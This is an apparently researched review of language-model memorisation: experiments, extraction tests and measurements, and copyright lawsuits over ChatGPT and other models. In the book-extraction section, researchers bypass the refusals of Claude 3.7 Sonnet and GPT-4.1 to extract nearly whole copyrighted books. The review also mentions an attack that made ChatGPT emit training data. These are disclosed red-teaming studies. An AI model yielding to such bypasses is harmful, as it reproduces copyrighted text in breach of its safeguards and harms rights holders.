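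Speicher and colleagues also tested which part of the preceding text a model needs to recall a token. They kept the tokens just before the target and replaced everything earlier with random letters from the same alphabet. For well-memorised 26-letter strings, keeping less than a tenth of the string was enough for nearly perfect recall. Opening tokens seemed to matter more in Xu and colleagues' models, perhaps because the tests differed. Speicher and colleagues predicted each token separately, with the correct tokens immediately before it, whereas Xu and colleagues' models had to continue from their own output, so one early mistake could spoil the rest. When Speicher and colleagues deleted the earlier text instead of replacing it, accuracy dropped drastically, which is closer to what happened when Xu and colleagues left out the opening.

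Learning new strings made a model forget old ones, but it also made later strings easier to learn. Pythia 1B needed 29 repetitions to reach 99% accuracy on its first 26-letter string, but only eight on a new one after it had memorised 15 others.

### Altered copies

Real training data contain many nearly identical passages. To measure their effect in *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 books. They inserted a different 100-token sequence in each book, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then used a membership test to try to distinguish the original sequences from similar ones they had left out.

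| Versions in the training data | Membership test score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Original plus nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Original plus nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Original only | 0.59 |

Repetition raised the score by 0.31 when the copies were exact. Copies with four replacements kept about 90% of that gain, and copies with 32 replacements kept about 30%. These percentages describe the test score for the whole set, and the score need not rise evenly with each copy. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), which describes the later journal version of the work, reports that a single copy with 10% of its text changed has 60–80% of the effect of an exact copy, and that copies with half their text changed still contribute.

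Developers often remove repeated passages from their training data, but many of their tools miss near-copies because they look for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. A few well-spaced changes break up every match of that length. In the Pile, a widely used training set, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one near-copy with at most four tokens replaced, and that one in ten had as many near-copies as exact copies. Counting only exact copies therefore underestimates how often a model was trained on a passage.

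Complete rewording has less consistent effects. Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. But when they planted paraphrased test questions, the model failed to answer the original questions.

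### Memories recovered by adding noise

The text that Wei and colleagues planted early in training seemed to disappear, but Duan and colleagues' work suggests that a model may retain a passage it has stopped reproducing. They selected complex passages that appeared only once in the training data of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, rather than planting text. The developers of both models had published the exact order of the training data and saved copies of the models at many stages. Duan and colleagues gave the model 32 tokens from a passage and compared its next 64 tokens with the source.

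Some outputs were more than 50 token edits from the source passage at one stage of training and fewer than ten at a later stage, although the model had not seen the passage again in between. Duan and colleagues took the earlier model, added a small random number to every parameter, and recorded its output. They repeated this 200 times for each passage and kept the closest match. This recovered many of the passages that the model would later reproduce, but not those that it never learned to reproduce or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures did not reliably recover the passages that it would later reproduce.

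The hidden passages already had much higher probabilities than the others, so a probability test would have detected them without added noise. The evidence that a single exposure was enough is weaker. Duan and colleagues excluded passages that shared a run of 30 tokens with other training text, but a near-copy with a change every 20 tokens would pass that filter. One of their examples is an automated reply from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, which probably recurs with different user names.

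### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured total storage, again with random data. Each of their sequences had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one such token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. A model that assigns probability p to a sequence can be used to compress it to −log₂ p bits, and the saving is the amount memorised:

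bits memorised = 704 − (−log₂ p)

For example, if p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the model has stored 604 bits of the sequence. Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of sequences and added up the bits stored for each set. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

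The constant varies with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' approach and finds 0.78 for its own family of transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives 2.0 for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a trained model. This figure is a lower bound because training was short and the measure excludes partly learned sequences.

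Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. Models trained on very little text could complete every training sequence from a 32-token prefix. As the training set grew, the success rate fell to the rate for unseen text, which means the remaining successes were good predictions and not recall. They also used the ratio of model capacity to data to predict how well a membership test would work. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three training sets and observed 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

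Their formula implies that the test is no better than guessing for an average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The largest *Hubble* model, at about 60 tokens per parameter, fits this pattern for passages with one copy. However, the test is nearly perfect for passages with 64 copies, so the result for an average passage should not be applied to heavily repeated ones.

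### Applying the results to commercial models

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* corpus. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation weakened with more data and strengthened with more parameters, so the net effect of increasing both is unclear. They tested only two model sizes and two corpus sizes, which is too few to extrapolate to the largest commercial systems.

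Capacity estimates require an even longer extrapolation, from models of at most 20 million parameters. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter held for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the model could store about 0.002 bits per training token. It could memorise at most a tiny fraction of its data, but the calculation doesn't show which passages those would be.

Commercial chatbots also go through further training, and their operators may filter the output. None of these experiments tested how those steps together affect planted text.

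Outsiders also rarely know how many copies and near-copies of a passage were in a commercial model's training data, or when in training they appeared. Small errors in the count could matter a lot. With 16 copies of each excerpt, Xu and colleagues' largest model recited at most 5,000 tokens exactly, a length it reached for two excerpts. With 32 copies, the maximum rose to 8,000 tokens, which it reached for 46 excerpts.

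## Measuring recall of known training text in open-weight models

Planting text in the training data requires training a model, which is too expensive at the size of the models people use. Researchers who study released models instead start with text they know was in the training data, because the developers published the data or court cases revealed it, and measure how readily the model reproduces that text. They can't choose how many copies were in the training data, so they need another way to show that the model isn't just predicting the text well. Both the methods and the estimates of how much a model has memorised changed a good deal between 2021 and 2026.

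### From GPT-2 to the prefix and suffix test

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, were the first to extract training text from a large language model in quantity. They generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2 and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as a much higher probability under GPT-2 than under a smaller model. They checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked texts and found that 604 contained memorised training text, including some people's names and contact details. The study showed that extraction was possible, but it could not estimate how common memorisation was because it missed any passage that GPT-2 had memorised but did not generate.

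Later researchers started from known training passages. They gave a model the prefix of a passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the suffix exactly, a method known as discoverable extraction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models of up to 6 billion parameters. The share of suffixes reproduced rose with model size, the number of copies of the passage in the training data and the length of the prefix. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic, so every doubling added a similar amount to the share. For the largest model, the share rose from 33% with a 50-token prefix to 65% with a 450-token prefix. These rates are far higher than for typical training text because the sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages.

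### Scoring the suffix

Discoverable extraction can only succeed or fail, and a single second-ranked token is enough to make it fail, as the Pythia example showed. Hayes and colleagues' probabilistic extraction instead uses the probability that the model generates the suffix, and it requires about the same amount of computation.

Cooper and colleagues ran both tests on the same passages in their work on near-verbatim extraction. They used 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, a model family whose developers published the data, and 10,000 emails of the energy company Enron from Pythia's training data. Each prefix and each suffix was 50 tokens long. In the probabilistic test, a suffix counted as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1% under top-k sampling with k = 40.

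| Model and text | Exact suffix under greedy decoding | Exact suffix with probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.25% | 0.69% |
| OLMo 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.33% | 1.02% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.61% |
| Pythia 1B, emails | 0.74% | 1.92% |
| Pythia 2.8B, emails | 1.81% | 3.53% |
| Pythia 6.9B, emails | 2.86% | 5.16% |
| Pythia 12B, emails | 3.84% | 6.52% |

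The probabilistic test found between 1.7 and 3.1 times as many extractable passages as the greedy test. Some of the additional passages would take many attempts to extract, since a suffix with a probability of 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. Both tests flagged almost no text from outside the training data: none of 2,000 other emails, and at most two of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from pages created after OLMo 2's training data ended.

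### Counting near-copies

Both of these tests reject an output that differs from the source by one comma. Near-verbatim extraction counts such outputs, but there are too many possible near-copies to check one by one, and sampling takes a lot of computation. If the near-copies have a combined probability of 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a combined probability of 0.1% would take about 100,000 samples per passage.

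They use a form of beam search instead, which builds several continuations at once and keeps only the most probable. The search works as follows:

1. Start from the prefix and keep up to 20 partial continuations at a time.
2. Extend each one with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates.
3. Keep the 20 candidates with the highest probability so far, and repeat.
4. At the last token, keep all 800 candidates, select those within five token edits of the true suffix, and add up their probabilities.

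The total can't exceed the true near-verbatim probability, because the search calculates each candidate's probability exactly and can only miss candidates. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. One variant also drops any partial continuation that can no longer end within five edits of the source.

The search works for memorised text because any 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% must consist mostly of the model's first-choice tokens. The geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least about 0.87. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, and ten such tokens would bring the product below 0.1%, so the continuation can contain at most nine. For the *Great Gatsby* passage described earlier, the exact suffix had a probability of 14.3%, and the search found near-copies with a combined probability of at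 least 71.6%.

For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the search found 2.57% of passages extractable when it allowed five edits and 1.42% when it required an exact match. The exact-match figure is lower than the 1.61% in the table because the search missed 19 passages. Greedy decoding with five edits allowed gave 1.62%.

The difference was larger for Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, which Cooper and colleagues divided into 13,390 overlapping excerpts. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 1,606 excerpts fell short of the 0.1% threshold for an exact copy but passed it when near-copies were counted. Their average near-verbatim probability was 8.6%, and the highest was 86.3%. For 1,289 of them, the exact suffix had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was outside the model's top 40. With the 7-billion-parameter model, only 76 excerpts passed the threshold only when near-copies were counted.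 Each excerpt starts 20 characters after the previous one, so a single memorised paragraph can account for many of the 1,606.

Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash, possibly because the training data contained several editions of the novel with slightly different punctuation. If so, an exact-match test against one edition will count a faithful copy of another as a failure. The pattern varies with the text. Exact copies made up a smaller share of the total probability for a typical extractable *Gatsby* excerpt in larger Llama 2 models, but a larger share for the Enron emails in larger Pythia models.

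### Using unseen text to set the threshold

The 0.1% threshold is a convention. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues instead calculate a threshold from matched controls. They call this a conformal test, after a statistical method that ranks a new observation against earlier ones.

The tester collects N control passages of the same kind as the candidate, which is the passage under test, and calculates every suffix's probability in the same way. The candidate's p-value is

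p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If the candidate were unseen text of the same kind as the N controls, its score would be equally likely to fall at any rank among the N + 1 scores, so its chance of ranking in the top K would be K/(N + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the candidate has to score above the fifth-highest control, which an unseen passage would do at most 5 times in 5,001. A false-positive rate below 1 in 5,001 requires more controls.

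Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data cutoff. They gave the model 50-token prefixes and tested suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

| Measure | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced under greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
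| Probability threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor is the rate at which the greedy test flags control passages, which the model can't have memorised. For 10-token suffixes, the floor is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so testing only training passages would considerably overstate memorisation. For one-token suffixes, the comparison is almost worthless, because greedy decoding got the token right for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

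The calibrated results suggest that long suffixes reveal more memorisation than short ones, whereas in the greedy results short suffixes appear to reveal ten times as much as long ones. Many unseen passages have a 10-token continuation that the model can predict with near certainty, so a training passage needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out. Unseen passages almost never have a predictable 50-token continuation, so a probability of about 1 in 112,000 is already unusual. This is more than 100 times lower than the conventional threshold of 0.1%, which suggests that earlier studies of 50-token suffixes missed many memorised passages.

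The result depends on the quality of the controls. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, and most of these had high scores. Such contamination raises the threshold, so fewer passages count as memorised. At the strictest level the controls allowed, removing the 12 passages increased the estimated memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Poor matching can also make the threshold too low, if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons other than memorisation. Differences in date could cause this. OLMo 2 may have been trained on many news reports about an event in 2022, which would help it predict a Wikipedia article on that event even if it had not memorised the article. It would not have this help with an event in 2024. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching is always a best effort, and that the stated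 false-positive rate holds only for text like the controls.

The guarantee also applies to one passage at a time. Someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at the 0.1% level should expect about five false claims. Limiting the chance of any false claim across all 5,000 to 0.1% would take about five million controls.

### How much of a book a model has memorised

A book is a single document and not a sample from a population, so the conformal test doesn't apply to it. Cooper and colleagues instead score every overlapping 50-token suffix in the book and compare the scores with those from a newer book by the same author. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, using controls published after the training cutoff. The threshold for each pair of books is the highest probability of any suffix in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The memorised share is the percentage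 of the older book's characters that lie in at least one suffix above the threshold.

The researchers first had to remove quotations from the controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in Llama's training data. Leaving in one famous quotation could have pushed the threshold close to 1.

| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Memorised share | Share at 100,000 times the threshold |
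|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Not reported |

These thresholds are very low because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has an average probability of about 0.38 per token. Most of *The Da Vinci Code* was more predictable than that to Llama, but no 50-token stretch of original prose in *The Secret of Secrets* was. As the last column shows, most of the memorised text still passes when the threshold is 100,000 times higher, so the result doesn't depend on borderline cases.

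Much of this text would never appear in practice. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At 1,000 attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose counting a passage as extractably memorised only if it passes the matched threshold and a user could generate it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word and 18.7% with up to five token edits per suffix. More than half of the book passes the matched threshold but is too improbable to extract by ordinary sampling.

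The limit of 100,000 attempts is only illustrative, and the share of the book that can be extracted also depends on the method. Beam search, which takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, recovered 10.4% of the book exactly. This included 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

The memorised shares are less certain than the Wikipedia results. Each threshold is the maximum score in a single control book, so it has no known false-positive rate. The problem with dates applies here too, because Llama's training data may include summaries, reviews and discussions of *The Da Vinci Code* but nothing about the plot of its 2025 sequel. The test also can't identify the source of a memorised passage, which may be a quotation on a website rather than the book file.

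### Coverage figures built from short matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a different way of measuring how much of a book a model can reproduce. It reports that, after fine-tuning, commercial and open-weight models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the procedure behind this figure is invalid.

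The procedure divides a book into excerpts of about 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarises each excerpt at about half its length, and the fine-tuned model expands each summary into prose 100 times. Any run of five or more words that an output shares with any part of the book counts as covered, excluding five-word runs that also appear in the prompt. The coverage figure combines the matches from all outputs. For a book with 300 excerpts, that is 30,000 outputs, with roughly 100 times as much text as the book.

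Cooper objects that five words are too few, since researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any story about a kitchen. A summary can also give a model enough detail to produce a match without having memorised the text. If the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh, the model can easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". The filter would miss this because the summary never contains five of those words in a row. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its own excerpt.

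One of the study's comparisons supports the objection. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books and described the result as near-zero extraction. Yet coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% before any fine-tuning to 19.4% afterward, while the longest matching run stayed at 18 words. If 19.4% coverage can accompany near-zero extraction, a similar figure elsewhere in the study is hard to interpret as extraction of a fifth of a book.

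These objections don't apply to the study's longest matches. Some single outputs contained hundreds of consecutive words from a book, which Cooper accepts as real extraction. His argument shows that the coverage figures have an unknown error rate. Running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained would estimate that rate. If a control like this showed how many short matches to expect by chance, even short matches could be valid evidence when taken together.

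### Can models complete text they were not trained on?

Another group of researchers doubts extraction for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that a model can complete a long passage exactly even when the passage was not in its training data. This argument depends on how membership in the training data is defined. A common definition counts a passage as a member if it shares a long enough n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with some training document.

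Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) challenged this definition in *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*. They found passages that a model could complete, removed them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them. The remaining data still contained duplicates that the removal had missed, near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments. The researchers also built fine-tuning datasets that taught a model to complete a chosen passage even though the data contained no long run of it. They concluded that no single value of n gives a satisfactory definition of membership.

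Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training passage should count as a member of the training data. In their definition, the tester sets a number of permitted edits, and a passage is unseen only if no training text is within that many edits of it. By this standard, a model that completes a passage after training on a near-copy has memorised it, so the case is not a counterexample. They make the same criticism of Morris and colleagues' tests on web text, since deduplication can leave near-copies in the training data.

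The Wikipedia controls in the near-verbatim study provide some support for this reply, because they show that a page's creation date is poor evidence that its text is new. Cooper and colleagues found five passages from supposedly new pages that at least one OLMo 2 model could reproduce exactly or almost exactly, and traced all five to older text. One came from a 2025 page about a provincial board in the Philippines, and about 80 other pages, most of them created in 2020, used the same wording.

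Calibrating the threshold against controls addresses a different part of the objection. If a model can often complete unseen passages of a certain kind, the controls will also score highly, and the threshold will rise until few or no candidates pass. The same applies to prompts that contain the answer and prompts found by an algorithmic search. Showing that one kind of test produces false positives doesn't undermine another test whose false-positive rate is known.

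Although their conclusions differ, both sides reject exact matching as a definition of membership. The reply is less convincing for the specially built datasets. If the training data contain a passage only as scattered fragments, there may be no single training sequence within a few edits of it, and ordinary controls won't include passages prepared this way. A high probability would still show that the model had learned the passage from its training data, but not that any document in the data contained it. Extraction is therefore stronger evidence of what a model has stored than of which files its developers used.

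### What a failed extraction does not show

The conformal test limits false positives but does not measure how many memorised passages it misses. If a passage scores below the threshold, the tester makes no claim about whether it was memorised. Llama 3.1 70B gave almost no sign of having memorised the novel *Killer Instinct*, even though the novel was in its training data. The failed extraction therefore did not prove that Meta had left the book out.

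A passage can also fail one test and pass another. Under top-40 sampling, the model had zero probability of producing the exact suffixes of the 1,289 *Gatsby* excerpts, so they would fail an exact test however many attempts the tester made. But the model produced close variants of them often enough for the excerpts to count as extractable. The result also depends on the prompt, as the effects of prefix length and starting point showed. A failed extraction therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt, decoding rule and scoring method tested.

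Further training can hide memorised text without removing it. Models trained as chatbots rarely continue a passage when given only its prefix, because they have learned to respond to the user instead. Cooper points to earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted parts of *New York Times* articles it had memorised during its original training.

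## Recall observed in commercial systems and in court

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights and training data of their main models private. An outsider can send a prompt and read the reply, but usually can't calculate the probability of a passage, fully control the decoding rule or check whether the passage was in the training data. That rules out probabilistic extraction and makes calibrated thresholds impractical. The main evidence left is the model's output, which must match a source at enough length that chance and good prediction are unlikely explanations.

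The reply also depends on more than what the model has memorised. In a September 2026 court brief, OpenAI (2026) describes four measures against regurgitation. It removes repeated passages from the training data and, since GPT-3, near-copies as well. It adjusts the training process to discourage memorisation, for example by using every excerpt once before repeating any. It trains models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it runs a filter that checks outputs against passages that models tended to regurgitate in internal tests. The first two measures reduce memorisation, while the other two only try to keep memorised text out of the output and don't always succeed. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 2023 attack that made ChatGPT output training data at 150 times the normal rate.

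Conversely, a chatbot with web search can copy a news article it has just fetched without having memorised any of it, and the output looks the same either way.

### Extracting whole books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tried to extract eleven copyrighted books published before 2020 and some older public-domain books. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily.

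The researchers split the opening sentence or two of a book into a prefix and a suffix, gave the model the prefix and asked it to continue word for word. If one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the suffix, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end, or until they had made a fixed number of requests. Gemini and Grok complied directly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

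Ahmed and colleagues scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the proportion of the book that the output reproduces in long, nearly exact blocks. Because this method discards short matches, it avoids the main weakness of coverage figures built from five-word matches. The table gives the results of one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Safeguards bypassed |
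|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score doesn't measure how much of the book it had memorised. The extraction cost $2.44 for Gemini and $8.16 for Grok, according to Rijo, compared with $55 to $135 per book for Claude. The longest matching block in the study was 9,070 words.

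Claude also produced at least 94% of a second copyrighted book and of two in the public domain. But most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. Ahmed and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model to get as much text as possible, and they warn against using the results to rank the models. The study shows that people could extract some entire books from commercial systems in 2025, but its sample was weighted towards heavily memorised books, so it can't be used to estimate how many books could be extracted.

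The researchers told the companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### How often users receive training text

A passage can be easy to extract and still almost never reach a user. The two are related as follows:

share of conversations containing the passage = share with a prompt that could elicit it × chance that such a prompt succeeds

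Extraction experiments measure how often a model reproduces a text when prompted for it. Chat logs measure that rate multiplied by how often users ask for the text. If one conversation in a million included a request for the opening of a novel, and the model always supplied it, the passage would appear in only 0.0001% of conversations.

The most disputed count from chat logs comes from lawsuits that *The New York Times* and four other news groups brought against OpenAI. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or about one in every 833,000 conversations. OpenAI gives similar counts in its brief against a group of authors suing over 212 books. All figures below are OpenAI's own.

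| Whose expert searched | Works searched for | Rate | Roughly one conversation in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News articles | 0.00012% | 833,000 |
| *The Times* and the Daily News group | Their own articles | 0.00011% | 900,000 |
| Ziff Davis | Its own articles | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Its own articles | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| *The Intercept* | Its own articles | 0.000002% | 50 million |
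| OpenAI | The authors' books | 0.00007% | 1.4 million |
| The authors | Their own books | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

Both sides' experts found very low rates, so the two sides disagree mostly about what the rates mean. OpenAI argues that the rates show regurgitation is extremely rare, that people don't use ChatGPT to read old articles, and that its models are trained to refuse such requests.

The counts include only text from the plaintiffs' own works, and most of the matches are short. The longest news passages OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 matches its expert found with the authors' books, 12 were no longer than 32 words, and the others were 67 and 122. Most of the matches would be too short to meet the usual research standard of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Aerni and colleagues' much higher figure for accidental copying is compatible with these counts, because it includes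 even shorter strings from any online source and measures the share of text, not of conversations.

The percentage also depends on how many irrelevant conversations are in the sample, since someone asking for help with a recipe is unlikely to receive a newspaper article. In an earlier dispute over access to the logs, OpenAI said in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were unrelated to their claims about outputs. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. Twenty-four matches would be at least 1.2% of those, or at least 10,000 times the rate in the full sample. This calculation is only illustrative, because the publishers had not yet received the logs and "unrelated" has no precise definition here.

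Even a very low rate of verbatim matches can produce many copies. Tobitt (2025), in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*, reports that the sample of 20 million logs was less than 0.05% of those OpenAI had stored, which implies a total of more than 40 billion. If the sample were representative, the full set of logs would contain at least 48,000 verbatim matches with these publishers' articles.

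The publishers deny that the sample of conversation logs is representative. In July 2026, before OpenAI filed its brief, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar the company from relying on it. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit, some of them in breach of a May 2025 order to preserve them, and replaced about 10% of the logs selected for the sample. The logs OpenAI first handed over had more than 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. The publishers want the court to treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation.

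Part of the publishers' complaint is that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles online. That would bias a count of copied articles but has less bearing on memorised text. The deletions could matter more for memorisation, but nobody can now check whether the deleted conversations contained memorised text more often. The sample also covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT, not businesses or software developers using the same models.

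Both sides also tested whether the models would reproduce articles. OpenAI reports that its expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. He then used adversarial prompts on 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content. Experts for *The Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models unavailable to the public. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each partly recovered article.

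A small percentage of a large collection can still be a lot of text. *The Times* alone is suing over about 6 million articles, and 2.6% of those is about 157,000. The authors' expert made more than 5.3 million attempts, mostly with prompts containing passages from the books. His longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI correctly describes this as only 0.62% of the novel, but a match that long is also strong evidence of memorisation.

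### Court rulings on memorisation

The clearest ruling so far came from the Munich Regional Court on November 11, 2025, in a case that GEMA, a German organisation representing songwriters and music publishers, brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced copyrighted song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that both the outputs and the copies of the lyrics memorised in the model infringed copyright. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

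In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also decided in late 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator, holding that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The cases involved different laws, models and kinds of work, so the courts were not disagreeing about the same facts.

In the United States, the main dispute is over fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Two California judges ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in both cases had not shown that anyone could extract substantial parts of their books. According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has yet decided whether a model contains a copy of the text it has memorised.

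The largest pending dispute combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In October 2025 he allowed the authors' claims about ChatGPT's outputs to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs that were substantially similar to George R.R. Martin's novels. Substantial similarity does not require word-for-word copying, so the decision did not settle anything about memorisation.

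In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial. The publishers pressed their claims about outputs only against Microsoft, because the court had not yet ruled on their request for sanctions against OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI repeated its count of 24 matches in an October brief, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. As of November 11, he had not ruled on fair use, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Stein could decide whether training was fair use without settling how often ChatGPT reproduces articles.

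### Whether memorised text is a copy

Lemley and Cooper argue that US courts will probably find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract from it. They say existing law gives little guidance because courts have not had to decide whether something that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. They expect judges to look at what the model does in practice. They present this as a prediction about current law, consider the result unsatisfying as policy, and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss.

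The opposing view is that memorised text is a copy even if it is hard to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann had made a similar argument in *The Files are in the Computer*. US law defines a copy as a material object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, including with the help of a machine. A compressed file counts even though it is unreadable without software, and supporters of this view see no reason to treat model weights differently. In its brief, OpenAI states that a model stores no particular excerpt of its training data, but accepts that models can encode specific sequences of text, which it describes as highly atypical.

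The Munich case doesn't help much in choosing between these views, because simple prompts produced the lyrics, so the facts would probably satisfy either test. The tests differ for text that a model has memorised but rarely produces, such as much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B. All of that text counts if memorised text is itself a copy. If extraction must be straightforward, even the 12.3% of the novel that Cooper and colleagues found extractable within 100,000 attempts may not count, since few people would call that many attempts straightforward.

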